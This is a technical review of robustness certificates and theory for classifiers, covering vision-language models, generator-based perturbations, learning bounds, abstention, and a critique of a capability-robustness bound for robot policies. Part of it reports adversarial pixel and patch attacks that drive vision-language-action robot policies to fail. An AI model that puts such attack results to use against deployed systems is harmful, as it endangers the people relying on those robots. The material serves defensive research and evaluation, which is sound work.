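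The paper comes closest to testing coverage in an experiment with attributes missing from the training data. For example, Niazi and colleagues trained a smile detector on faces without glasses, took the neighbours from the same group, and certified faces with glasses. Certified accuracy fell most for glasses, high cheekbones and missing beards. But these certificates start from a face that already has glasses on, so the experiment doesn't test whether the ellipsoid around a face without glasses includes the same face with them. It probably doesn't if none of the neighbours wears glasses.

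### An arc between two captions

Vision-language models such as CLIP turn photographs and captions into vectors of length 1, called embeddings. To classify a photograph, the model picks the label whose caption has the embedding most similar to the photograph's. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) also uses captions to describe the semantic change, so it needs no pictures of that change.

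Their example is a photograph of gyoza, a kind of dumpling. The embeddings of "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza" define a plane. The method splits the photograph's embedding into a part of length r within this plane and a remainder w perpendicular to it. It then rotates the part in the plane towards the second caption and leaves w alone:

γ(φ) = r (cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + w

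Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the plane. As φ changes, the embedding moves along an arc. At each angle, the lead of one label over another is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C are constants for that pair of labels. The prediction can change only where one of these leads is zero, so solving the equations gives every change exactly, without sampling. On a scale where 1 is the angle of the second caption, the prediction stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then becomes "samosa". With "soft" in the caption, it changes to "dumplings" at 0.63, and with "on a plate" it doesn't change at all.

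The model's image encoder runs only once, on the original photograph. The interval is therefore exact for the arc, but it applies to a photograph of a more triangular gyoza only if that photograph's embedding lies on the arc. Yang and colleagues relax this by letting the embedding lie up to a distance b from the arc. A label then holds if its lead over every other label is greater than b‖u_c − u_c′‖, where u_c and u_c′ are the two labels' caption embeddings. They tried various values of b and found that predictions in the certified intervals almost always held for random embeddings within that distance of the arc. This checks the algebra but doesn't show how far the embeddings of real photographs lie from the arc, which they leave to future work.

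The formal assumption is that a matching photograph and caption are always within b of each other. This can make the bound useless. Embeddings have length 1, so no lead can exceed ‖u_c − u_c′‖, and the method certifies nothing once b reaches 1. Matching photographs and captions in CLIP commonly have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, which is a distance of 1.18. The certificate only requires a limit on the distance between the arc and the altered photograph's embedding. This distance may be much smaller, and a tester could measure it with photographs of the same dish in different shapes.

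Yang and colleagues tested the arc indirectly. They used image-generating models to make gradually changing sequences, fitted an arc to the embeddings of each sequence, and compared the share of each arc on which the original label held. For pictures of pets, the shares differed by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 10 to 18 points when they drew a straight line between the first and last images instead. On real photographs, the average difference was 11.3 points for the colour of cars and 26.8 points for the viewpoint of aircraft. The caption-based arc did slightly worse than the straight line for aircraft backgrounds (14.9 against 13.0 points) and for style on the Caltech101 dataset (11.9 against 10.5), although they say that their method beat the straight line consistently.

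These tests are weaker than they look. The vision-language model itself ordered the real photographs by their similarity to the caption, so the reference depends partly on the model under test. Several differences were zero, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen because the label never changed along the reference path. An average difference also doesn't limit how large the difference can be for a single photograph. The 0.77 figure is therefore exact for the arc, but for real gyoza it is only an estimate with unknown error.

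### Latent noise and switched concepts

Zhang and colleagues certified both the concept bottlenecks and the ordinary classifiers they compared. For changes to the generator's latent code, they apply the usual smoothing formula to the code instead of the image. For named concepts such as wing colour, they switch each concept on or off with probability ρ, generate an image, and take a vote over many of these images.

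Suppose an attacker switches one concept before the vote. That concept was in its original state in a share 1 − ρ of the random images, and is now in that state in only a share ρ. If the winning label had a vote share p above 1 − ρ, the worst possible classifier reduces it to

ρ + (p − 1 + ρ)(1 − ρ)/ρ

With ρ = 0.1, the result stays above one half after one switch only if p is above 94.4%, and after two switches only if p is above about 99.4%. A unanimous vote over 1,000 samples in a ten-class problem is just enough to establish the higher figure, so no certificate from that many samples can cover three switches at this noise level.

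On ten easily separated classes, the average certificate at ρ = 0.1 covered 1.8 switches. On bird pictures, it covered 0.002 switches for the ordinary classifier and 0.001 for the bottleneck. Certificates come in whole numbers of switches, so at most one bird picture in 500 had a certificate for even one switch, although the smoothed classifiers kept the original label about 95% of the time. The bird classifiers were very sensitive to the generator's concepts. Without smoothing, switching one random concept changed the ordinary classifier's label 43% of the time, though some of those switches may have changed the species in the picture.

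Under latent noise with σ = 0.1, the average certified radius for birds was 0.103 for the ordinary classifier and 0.092 for the bottleneck model. Both models reached 0.246 on the easy classes. These radii are in units of the generator's code and cannot be converted into a change in posture or plumage.

All the test images came from the generator. Zhang and colleagues kept only those on which the two classifiers agreed and counted the agreed label as correct, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with the models' earlier answers rather than with a bird expert's labels. They warn that results may differ for real images outside the generator's range. The certified classifier also takes a code or a list of concepts as its input, so to use it on a photograph, someone would first have to find a code that reproduces the photograph, and for many photographs no exact code exists.

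## What can be proved when the set of allowed changes is arbitrary?

A certificate covers one trained classifier around one input. Other theorems apply to whole classes of classifiers and bound how many training examples a robust classifier needs or how low its error can go. Some of these theorems hold for any perturbation set S(x), including rotations and face edits, because their proofs never add δ to x or measure the length of δ. The proofs rely instead on assumptions about the class of classifiers, the data, or what a classifier may do with a doubtful input.

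### Learning from examples

Suppose a learner gets m labelled images, none of them attacked, and must produce a classifier with low robust error. Robust error is the share of images x for which some member of S(x) gets a wrong label. Without an attacker, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the class of classifiers the learner considers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that label numbers positive above some threshold have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but can never label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative. Learning without an attacker is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and the learner can then choose the classifier in the class with the fewest training errors.

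*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proved that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning for any S(x) that is never empty. However, the learner may have to return a classifier from outside the class.

The counterexample uses 3m inputs that all have the true label +1 and whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Each classifier in the class outputs −1 at one point in each of m of these sets and +1 everywhere else, and no two classifiers output −1 at the same point. The class has VC dimension at most 1. Now suppose the data come from only 2m of the inputs, and one classifier in the class is robust on all of them.

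A learner who has seen m of these inputs can pick a classifier with no weak spots on them. Its m weak spots then lie among the other 2m sets. Half of those sets belong to the data, but the learner can't tell which half from the sample. On average, m/2 of the weak spots fall on the data, so the robust error averages at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every m into a single class of VC dimension 1 for which no number of examples is enough.

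In the 3m-input example, a majority vote of any three classifiers in the class solves the problem. At any point at most one of the three is wrong, so the vote is right everywhere, though the vote itself isn't in the class. The general proof also builds a vote:

1. For every small group of training examples, find a classifier in the class that is right on all permitted changes of those examples. This gives a finite list of classifiers.
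2. Collect all permitted changes of all training examples, of which there may be infinitely many. If every classifier on the list is right on exactly the same ones of two changed inputs' labels, the two inputs are interchangeable, so keep only one of them. A finite number remain.
3. However one weights the remaining inputs, ordinary learning theory guarantees that some classifier on the list has a weighted error below 1/3. Boosting, a standard method that gives more weight to inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong, combines such classifiers into a vote. On every remaining input, at least 5/9 of the votes are right.
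4. The vote is therefore right on every permitted change of every training example. A small part of the sample is enough to reconstruct it, and a standard argument about compression then limits its robust error on new images.

To reach a robust error of at most e with probability 1 − φ, this learner needs

m = O( (VV*/e) ln(VV*/e) + (1/e) ln(1/φ) )

examples. V is the VC dimension, and V* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. V* is always below 2^(V+1), so for V = 10 it could be as high as 2,047, but for linear classifiers it is only proportional to V. The size of S(x) doesn't appear in the formula. An earlier bound by Idan Attias and colleagues, for attackers with k possible changes per input, grew slightly faster than k.

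The formula assumes that some classifier in the class has zero robust error. If none does, the learner can still find one whose robust error is within e of the best in the class, but the number of training examples it needs grows roughly as 1/e². This guarantee is of little use if S(x) is so large that even the best classifier has high robust error.

The theorem is also hard to use with neural networks. Step 1 requires classifiers that are right on every permitted change, while adversarial training checks only the changes its attack finds. A network's VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, so for a network with many millions of weights the formula gives sample sizes that few datasets reach.

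Montasser and colleagues noted that a finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. If an attacker can turn any input into any other, only a classifier that gives every input the same answer can withstand the attack. If one such classifier is always right, a single example identifies it, even if the class contains every possible classifier. The same three researchers closed this gap in their 2022 paper *Adversarially Robust Learning*, which defines a different dimension that is finite exactly when robust learning is possible. The paper also gives a near-optimal learner and shows that their 2019 learner can be far from optimal.

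In 2021 they also studied learners who don't know S(x) and can only test candidate classifiers against an attacker. They proved an upper bound on the number of successful attacks such a learner needs, again without assumptions about S(x). The result suits changes such as snow or ageing, where no one can write down S(x), but the guarantee depends on how good the attacker used in training is at finding successful attacks.

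### Error that no classifier can avoid

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated how well the best possible classifier can do. For two equally common classes and an input-aware attacker, the least possible error is

(1 − C) / 2

C is calculated by pairing the inputs of one class with those of the other. A pair scores 0 if the two perturbation sets have an image in common and 1 if they don't. C is the lowest average score that any pairing can achieve, so finding it is an optimal transport problem.

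If an attacker can turn two inputs from different classes into the same image, the classifier gives that image one label, which is wrong for one of the two inputs. A pairing in which 40% of pairs can be merged this way therefore forces an error of at least 20%. Bhagoji and colleagues also proved that some classifier achieves the bound set by the pairing with the largest share of such pairs.

The theorem requires each S(x) to be non-empty and closed, and not to expand suddenly when x changes slightly. A continuous generator with a closed, bounded range of parameters meets these conditions. The classifier can be any function, apart from technical exceptions.

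In the earlier bell-curve example, with centres at 2 and −2 and shifts of up to 1, the input-aware attacker caused an error of 15.9%. Bhagoji and colleagues' result for bell-shaped classes shows that no other classifier could have done better. This calculation uses additive changes, which shift a whole class without altering its shape, but the transport formula also applies to changes that aren't additive.

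Rotating the digits 6 and 9 gives a simple example. Assume that rotation is exact, with no blurring or lost corners, and that the nines are the same collection of shapes as the sixes, turned by 180°. With unlimited rotation, a 6 and its matching 9 have the same perturbation set. Each such pair adds 0 to C, so C = 0 and the least possible error is 50%, the same as guessing. If only 30% of the sixes had matching nines, C would be 0.7 and the least possible error would be 15%.

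The attacker needs only a quarter turn in either direction, not unlimited rotation, because a 6 turned 90° one way is the same picture as the matching 9 turned 90° the other way. If people tilt their handwritten digits by up to 10° either way, rotations of 80° are enough to make some pairs indistinguishable.

The result is fragile because scanned digits don't match exactly. No 9 in a real dataset is a perfect rotation of a 6, so the perturbation sets never meet, C = 1, and the least error on that dataset is zero. A classifier could achieve this by memorising every scan at every angle. A tester could get a more realistic figure by also letting the attacker make small pixel changes, so that near-matches count as matches.

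Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for ℓ2 pixel changes on three image datasets, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes. Adversarially trained networks had higher error than the theoretical minimum, and the gap grew as larger changes were allowed. On CIFAR-10, training stopped working when the limit on changes exceeded 1.5. A bound computed from a sample is, on average, lower than the true minimum, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance patterns in it. Part of the gap may therefore be error that no classifier could avoid on new images.

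### More than two classes

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, extended the method to any number of classes. For each input v in a finite dataset, let p_v be its probability and q_v the chance that the classifier gets it right under attack. The best robust accuracy is the largest possible value of

Σ p_v q_v

subject to one constraint for every group of inputs from different classes whose perturbation sets all share an image. Within such a group, the q_v can't add up to more than 1, because the attacker can make all the inputs look alike.

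With three equally likely inputs from three classes, the best accuracy is 1/3 if all three sets share an image. If each pair of sets overlaps but no image is in all three, a classifier can reach 1/2 by choosing at random between the two possible labels in each overlap. (The paper prints such values as losses, but they are accuracies.) In that second case, a classifier that always gives the same label to the same image can get only one of the three inputs right. So randomising can help with three classes, though it never helps with two.

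The number of groups grows quickly. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, though leaving them out didn't change the computed bound. The best certified CIFAR-10 models had error rates of 60% at a limit of 1 and 80% at a limit of 2, while the minimum possible error for the dataset was zero at both limits. Overlap between the classes in the dataset therefore explains none of the error for pixel attacks of these sizes.

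García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, treat continuous distributions as well as finite datasets. Their transport problem matches one distribution per class, and they prove that the attacker can always attack optimally by merging groups of at most K inputs, where K is the number of classes. The attacker's penalty can also rise gradually with the size of the change, instead of becoming infinite at a fixed limit. They assume that permitted changes preserve the true label, which they call "simply a modeling choice", and this assumption produces the 50% error in the case of 6 and 9.

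### Data from a smooth generator

A finite dataset gives only an estimate of the unavoidable error, because nobody knows the full distribution of real images. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the geometry of high-dimensional data to derive explicit limits for attackers who can move an input only a bounded distance. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assume that every image is the output g(z) of a generator g, where each of the d entries of the code z follows a standard normal distribution. They also assume that g is smooth, so moving the code by a distance t changes the image by at most ω(t), which is small when t is small.

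Consider any classifier that gives each of K labels to an equal share of the images, and let a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K). Fawzi and colleagues proved that a code movement of at most t can change the prediction for at least a share

K [ Φ(a + t) − Φ(a) ]

of the images. The same share can be changed in pixel space by perturbations no longer than ω(t). The table shows this minimum share.

| Number of equally common labels | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
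|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.3% | 68.3% | 95.4% |
| 10 | 62.6% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 83.5% | 97.8% | over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include d, the number of code entries, although the typical length of a code is about √d. A movement of 2 is therefore a fifth of the typical length with 100 entries and a fiftieth with 10,000.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among regions of codes that contain the same share of the Gaussian distribution, a region with a single flat boundary grows least when every point within distance t is added. Applying this to the codes that don't get label i gives a minimum for the share of codes that get label i and lie within distance t of a code with another label. Adding these minimums over all labels gives the formula. A classifier is therefore most stable when its boundaries are flat in the space of codes, and it can be much less stable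 when it divides the codes into many separate pockets, like a checkerboard.

The smoothness assumption is needed only to convert code distances into pixel distances. If an attacker changes the code directly, the result holds for any generator whose codes have a bell-shaped distribution. This is one of the few general limits that apply directly to latent-space attacks.

However, the theorem is about changed predictions, which aren't necessarily errors. It also applies to a perfect classifier that gives every generated image its true label. If ten true classes are equally common, moving the latent code by a distance of 1 can change the true label of at least 88.7% of images. The theorem alone therefore doesn't prove that an attacker can cause mistakes without changing the true label. It does limit certificates, which guarantee an unchanged prediction. No classifier that uses ten labels equally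 often can have a certified latent radius above 1 for more than 11.3% of images.

The limit also weakens if the generator takes the label as a separate input, as Song and colleagues' network does. If that generator always produces the requested class, a correct classifier's label stays the same however far the attacker moves the code. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that such generators count as non-smooth, because they use a different function for each class.

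The bounds were tested on photographed house numbers and CIFAR-10, using a generator whose code has 100 entries. The figures below give how large a change is enough to alter the prediction for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical length of a code or an image. The measured range covers three classifiers per dataset.

| Dataset | Type of change | Theoretical maximum | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
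| House numbers | Code | 1.6% | 0.61–0.66% |
| | Image, staying within the generator's output | 36% | 3.1–3.3% |
| | Image, any pixel change | 36% | 0.39–1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Code | 1.6% | 0.25–0.36% |
| | Image, staying within the generator's output | 10% | 0.48–0.83% |
| | Image, any pixel change | 10% | 0.02–0.20% |

For changes to the generator's input code, measured robustness is within a factor of about 2.5 of the theorem's maximum on house numbers and about 6.5 on CIFAR-10. For pixel changes, it is at least 25 times below the maximum, and 500 times below for the least robust CIFAR-10 network. Fawzi and colleagues attribute part of the pixel gap to a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. Whatever the reason, the theorem doesn't explain why these networks fail under such tiny pixel changes.

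The experiments don't test whether real photographs fit the assumptions. A continuous generator whose input codes are drawn from a Gaussian distribution can move gradually from any image it produces to any other, so its output must include pictures halfway between a cat and a lorry. There may be no such path through real photographs. Fawzi and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for generators that only approximate the real distribution, but the approximation error is added to the bound. If that error is larger than the pixel changes the defender cares about, the bound is of little use.

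A further theorem connects robustness to generated changes with robustness to arbitrary pixel changes. Suppose a classifier replaces each submitted image with the nearest image the generator can produce, then labels the replacement. Any pixel change that alters the prediction must then be at least half as long as the shortest change that alters it while staying within the generator's output. This guarantee requires the defender to find the nearest image exactly, which is hard when the generator is a neural network.

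### Counting attributes instead of pixels

Joshi and colleagues, whose face-editing attacks appeared earlier, proved a result that replaces the number of pixels with the number of attributes under the attacker's control. It covers two bell-shaped classes with centres θ and −θ and standard deviation σ, and a linear classifier with a weight vector w of length 1. The attacker adds a mixture of k fixed patterns to the image, changing no pixel by more than ε. The error under attack is then at most

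exp( −(⟨w, θ⟩ − kABε)² / 2σ² )

as long as the expression in the inner brackets isn't negative. Here ⟨w, θ⟩ measures how well the classifier lines up with the true difference between the classes, B is the largest weight that the classifier gives to any one pattern, and A depends on how the patterns spread over the pixels. The comparable bound for an attacker who controls every pixel has √d in place of kAB, where d is now the number of pixels. (The supplement by Joshi and colleagues states the theorem with √k, but its proof gives k.)

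The number of pixels can still matter, because A can depend on it. For a single pattern of length 1, A is the sum of the absolute pixel values. If the pattern affects only one pixel, A = 1. If it spreads evenly over 10,000 pixels, each value is 0.01 and A = 100, which is again √d. Brightening every pixel by the same amount is such a pattern. An attacker who can change only this attribute can do as much damage to a classifier that relies on overall brightness as an attacker who fully controls the pixels. Limiting an attacker to a few attributes therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect.

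The paper's abstract describes its bounds as showing that semantic adversarial examples exist, but the theorem gives an upper limit on error, so it can only show that attacks are rare. The theorem also doesn't cover the neural face editors in the experiments, because its proof requires the classifier's score to change linearly with δ, which isn't true of face editors or deep classifiers.

### Permission to abstain

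All of these results compare the classifier's answer with the original label and require an answer for every input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops both requirements. The attacker can replace test inputs with anything, and the correct answer is the true label of the submitted input, so a 6 turned into a 9 should be classified as a 9. In return, the classifier may abstain, and the learner sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer.

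Both concessions are necessary. A learner whose training examples are all alike can't know the labels of very different inputs, so it must be able to abstain. If the learner fixes its rules before seeing the test inputs, an attacker who finds one input that it accepts and mislabels can submit that input repeatedly and raise the error rate to 100%. A learner that first sees the test inputs as a batch can detect the suspicious cluster of copies.

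Their algorithm, Rejectron, works with two labels and a class of finite VC dimension V that contains the true labelling rule:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the n training examples.
2. After the attacker submits n test inputs, look for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs still accepted.
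3. Reject every input on which h and c disagree, and repeat. Stop when no such c disagrees with h on more than a share e of the test inputs.

The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training examples. If the algorithm accepted inputs that h misclassified, and these made up more than a fraction e of the test inputs, the true rule would be a valid choice for c and the algorithm would not have stopped. The error on the attacked batch is therefore at most e. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it rejects few new inputs of the same kind.

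With probability 1 − φ, both the error on the attacked batch and the share of ordinary test inputs that the algorithm would reject are at most

e = √( (2V/n) log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) log₂(1/φ)

For V = 10 and φ = 1%, this is 5.9% with n = 100,000 examples and 17% with 10,000. Ordinary learning without an attacker has a far smaller error, roughly V/n up to logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some increase over that rate is unavoidable, because for certain classes no learner can do better than a constant times √(V/n).

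The guarantee doesn't limit how many attacked inputs the classifier rejects, so an attacker who alters every image may make the system useless without getting a wrong answer accepted. Frequent rejections may be acceptable for a copyright filter, where staff can inspect the rejected videos, but much less so for a car that has to decide whether to brake. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits this work with the first abstention guarantees for arbitrary classes of finite VC dimension, and notes that its own algorithms may at least abstain on slightly perturbed inputs they would otherwise misclassify.

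The assumption that the class contains the true rule also matters. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no learner can in general reduce errors and rejections below a constant times √η. When η is 1%, that bound is a constant times 10%.

The attacker may know the training data, the classifier h and the algorithm's code, but has to submit the batch before the learner chooses which inputs to reject. Once the learner has published its choice, an attacker can look for a misclassified input that the learner accepted and repeat it in the next batch, so the learner has to rerun the algorithm on that batch before giving any answers.

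## Does the mutual-information bound on capability and robustness survive?

Theorems about labelling errors don't apply directly to a robot, because it chooses movements rather than labels. Tai's paper on robot-control models bounds the information that the robot's actions can carry. Its main theorem covers any generator, and also attackers who can't see the input. The theorem is right with one small correction, but it doesn't establish the trade-off claimed in the paper's title, that capability and robustness "cannot both be free".

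### Pixel attacks on robot policies

OpenVLA is a public vision-language-action policy with 7 billion parameters. It controls a robot arm by outputting seven numbers at each step: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The model divides the usual range of each number into 256 bins and picks one bin, so it has 256⁷ possible actions (*OpenVLA*, 2024).

Small pixel changes can make such policies fail. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked OpenVLA on LIBERO, four suites of simulated household tasks. They used the weights of its image encoder but not of the language model that picks the action. Without an attack, OpenVLA failed on 23.5% of tasks, and random noise hardly changed that. Optimised pixel changes raised the failure rate to 39% at ε = 2/255, 91% at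 4/255 and 100% at 8/255.

Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced its success rate from 96.5% to 18.2%, while Square Attack with 100 queries left it at 95.5%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 (51 colour levels) left it at 89.0%. Under PGD at 8/255, the success rate was 49.8% for a policy that writes out its reasoning before acting and 0.0% for one that reasons in internal codes.

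In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) used visible patches instead. They computed each patch in advance from recorded robot data and placed it where it didn't cover the robot or any object. Their strongest patches raised OpenVLA's average failure rate in simulation from 23.5% to 100%, and one patch succeeded in more than 43% of 100 trials on a real robot. Tai cites this paper as showing that PGD at 16/255 cut success from 95% to under 5%, but the paper's main experiments used patches, and OpenVLA's success rates before the attack ranged from 54% to 88%.

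### The theorem and its proof

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a choice among 256 equally likely bins has ln 256, or 5.5 nats. Mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which learning Y reduces the entropy of X.

Let X be the input, X̃ the attacked input and A* the action an expert would take on X. The policy takes action A on X and action Ã on X̃. Tai defines

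capability = I(A*; A)

robustness = I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ)

budget = H(A*) + I(X; X̃)

Capability measures how much the policy's action reveals about the expert's. Robustness measures how much the attacked action reveals about the clean one, minus how much δ reveals about the clean one. Tai subtracts the last term so that a policy can't raise its robustness by copying the attack into its actions. According to the theorem, capability plus robustness never exceeds the budget.

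The proof relies on the data processing inequality, which states that if Z is computed from Y alone, then Z carries at most as much information about any third quantity W as Y does, or I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;Y). For example, a photocopy of a letter can't reveal more about the letter's author than the original does.

1. Learning A can't remove more uncertainty about A* than there was to begin with, so I(A*;A) ≤ H(A*).
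2. The policy computes A from X, so A carries no more information about X̃ than X does: I(A;X̃) ≤ I(X;X̃). The policy also computes Ã from X̃, so I(A;Ã) ≤ I(A;X̃). Together these give I(A;Ã) ≤ I(X;X̃).
3. Mutual information is never negative, so subtracting I(A;δ) can't increase the total.

Adding the three inequalities gives the theorem.

### Any generator, with one condition

The proof assumes only that the clean action, input, attacked input and attacked action form a Markov chain, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. It doesn't require δ to be added to X or to be small. As Tai points out, the theorem therefore also holds when X̃ = g(X, δ), for a rotation, a recolouring or a diffusion edit, provided the attack affects the policy only through the resulting image. It holds whether the attacker chooses δ before or after seeing the input.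 For a universal perturbation, δ is constant, so I(A;δ) = 0 and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

For a policy that acts at random, Tai also requires the randomness behind Ã to be independent of X, A and δ. This condition justifies the step from X̃ to Ã but not the step from A to X̃, because an attacker who sees the randomly chosen clean action can encode it in the attacked image.

The paper doesn't discuss this case, but a small counterexample follows from its definitions. Suppose the image is a single grey level, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the expert always moves left. At levels 0 and 1, the policy chooses left or right at random with equal probability. At level 3 it always moves left, and at level 4 it always moves right. The attacker sees the random choice and submits level 3 if it was left and level 4 if it was right.

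The attacked action then always equals the clean one, so I(A;Ã) = ln 2. The change δ is 2, 3 or 4. A change of 2 or 4 determines the toss, but a change of 3, which happens half the time, gives no information about it, so I(A;δ) = ½ ln 2. Subtracting this leaves a robustness of 0.35 nats. The expert's action is certain and the attacked image is unrelated to the original, so the budget is zero and the inequality fails.

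Requiring that the attacker learn about A only through X fixes the problem. The problem doesn't arise for OpenVLA because it always picks its most likely action, which makes A a function of X.

### What the robustness score rewards

Tai doesn't draw the consequences in this part and the next two, but they follow from the paper's definitions and reported figures.

Mutual information measures how well one action predicts another, not whether the two agree. If a policy moves left on half of all images and right on the other half, and a universal perturbation makes it swap left and right every time, the perturbed action Ã still determines the original action A exactly. Robustness is then ln 2, the highest possible, even though every perturbed action is wrong.

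Now suppose an attacker slightly brightens the images on which the policy moves left and darkens the others, and the policy's actions don't change. I(A;Ã) is again ln 2, but δ determines the clean action, so I(A;δ) is ln 2 as well. Robustness is therefore zero, even though the attack had no effect.

The capability score has a similar flaw. A policy that always moves in the opposite direction to the expert gets full marks.

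### How large the budget is

I(X;X̃) can't exceed H(X), and it reaches that maximum whenever the attacked image determines the original. This happens with no attack, with a fixed δ added without clipping, and with any reversible generator, such as an exact quarter turn or a swap of the red and blue channels. A camera image turned on its side contains all the information in the original but may well stop a robot from working, so the budget can be at its maximum while the policy fails every time.

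To estimate I(X;X̃), Tai uses the formula

I(X; X̃) ≤ Σ ½ ln(1 + λᵢ/σ²)

where λᵢ is the variance of the images in direction i and σ² is the variance of the perturbation. This is a valid bound for Gaussian noise that is independent of the image. PGD chooses δ by looking at the image, so the formula needn't hold for it. Tai argues that the formula covers everything in the ℓ∞ ball, but the ball also contains δ = 0, which leaves I(X;X̃) at H(X). The only ceiling that holds for every attack in the ball is H(X) itself. For the 128 × 128 colour images used here, counting the possible images guarantees only that H(X) is below about 273,000 nats.

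At 8/255, the formula gives about 118,600 nats if every pixel value varies independently, and about 3,900 if the variances are estimated from 1,500 real frames. Tai attributes this thirtyfold reduction to the structure of natural images, but 1,500 frames can reveal variation in at most 1,499 of the 49,152 directions. The calculation counts the rest as zero, which alone reduces the number of directions counted 33-fold. The two estimates are almost the same per counted direction, at 2.4 and 2.6 nats, so more frames might raise the lower total considerably.

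For ℓ2 attacks, the paper gives the bound (d/2) ln(1 + ε²/σ_X²), where σ_X² is the variance of the image. This inverts the ratio by putting the attack's size in the numerator. If an image value's standard deviation is ten times that of the noise, the formula above gives a bound of 2.3 nats for that value, while the inverted ratio gives 0.005. With no attack, the inverted formula gives zero, but the true value is H(X). For independent Gaussian noise of typical length ε, spread evenly over d values, the bound should be (d/2) ln(1 + dσ_X²/ε²).

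A corollary gives a smaller budget. OpenVLA's policy computes its action only from the features its encoder extracts from each image, so the same proof works with the mutual information between the clean and attacked features. Tai estimates this at 61 to 116 nats for ε = 8/255, again using the Gaussian formula, with only 200 images.

Counting the possible actions gives a tighter limit without any of this. Robustness can't exceed the entropy of the action A, which is at most 7 ln 256, or 38.8 nats, for seven choices among 256 bins. The table compares the limits on capability plus robustness at 8/255, in nats.

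| LIBERO suite | H(A*) | Encoder budget | Limit from counting actions | Measured sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 26.8 | 113.9 | 65.6 | 8.9 |
| Object | 25.3 | 86.2 | 64.1 | 8.4 |
| Goal | 26.6 | 106.6 | 65.4 | 10.5 |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.1 | 141.7 | 64.9 | 3.6 |

The sum can therefore never exceed about 66 nats under any attack. The encoder term falls as ε grows, but its lowest reported value, for the Object suite at 16/255, is 38.9 nats. For every suite and attack size tested, the encoder bound is no tighter than the bound from counting the actions.

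### Why the bound doesn't prove a trade-off

Tai concludes that any change to a policy's architecture must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget. The proof doesn't support this, because it limits each quantity separately and then adds the limits. If a is at most 10 and b is at most 20, then a + b is at most 30, but a = 10 and b = 20 are still possible together.

In one of the paper's examples, there are finitely many inputs, the expert's action is to repeat the input, and δ is independent of the input. A policy that copies its input has a capability of H(A*) and a robustness of I(X;X̃), so both are at their maximum. Tai correctly presents this policy as proof that the budget is attainable, but it also shows that the inequality alone doesn't imply a trade-off.

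If δ depends on the input, the maximum may not be achievable. Tai searched a toy model for linear policies that come close to it. The median policy reached between 41% and 52% of the budget, depending on ε, and the best reached 93.4%. A gap below the maximum doesn't show that raising one quantity lowers the other.

The budget also depends on the policy, although Tai describes it as independent. PGD computes δ from the policy's gradients, so retraining the policy changes δ and therefore I(X;X̃).

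### The experiments

Tai checked the theorem in 308 settings and found no violations. Of these, 252 used a toy model with linear policies and random Gaussian noise, for which exact formulas exist. Another 48 used PGD on OpenVLA, covering four LIBERO suites, four values of ε and three random seeds, with 200 images each. Four used Square Attack, and the last four summed the terms over ten-step sequences from recorded demonstrations.

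These checks can reveal mistakes in the estimates, but they provide little evidence about the theorem, which already has a proof. The OpenVLA checks could hardly have failed, because they compared a sum that can't exceed about 66 nats with pixel budgets that averaged at least 2,900.

Measuring robustness was also difficult. A neural estimator gave values between −1.19 and −0.14 nats for I(A;Ã), but mutual information can't be negative. Tai reports this and instead estimates it from counts in 16 bins per action coordinate, which gave 0.88 to 1.53 nats. To estimate I(A;δ), the paper uses only the largest pixel change in each δ. PGD nearly always pushes at least one pixel to the limit, so this number barely varies and can carry almost no information about the action. The near-zero estimate therefore doesn't show that I(A;δ) itself is small.

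The paper proposes comparing defences by their slack, which is the budget minus both capability and robustness. A slack near zero is supposed to identify the best possible policies. The table gives results for the Spatial suite, with six attempts at each attack size.

| ε | Tasks completed | Measured robustness (nats) | Encoder slack (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5 of 6 | 1.26 | 206.3 |
| 4/255 | 4 of 6 | 1.35 | 152.2 |
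| 8/255 | 2 of 6 | 1.37 | 105.0 |
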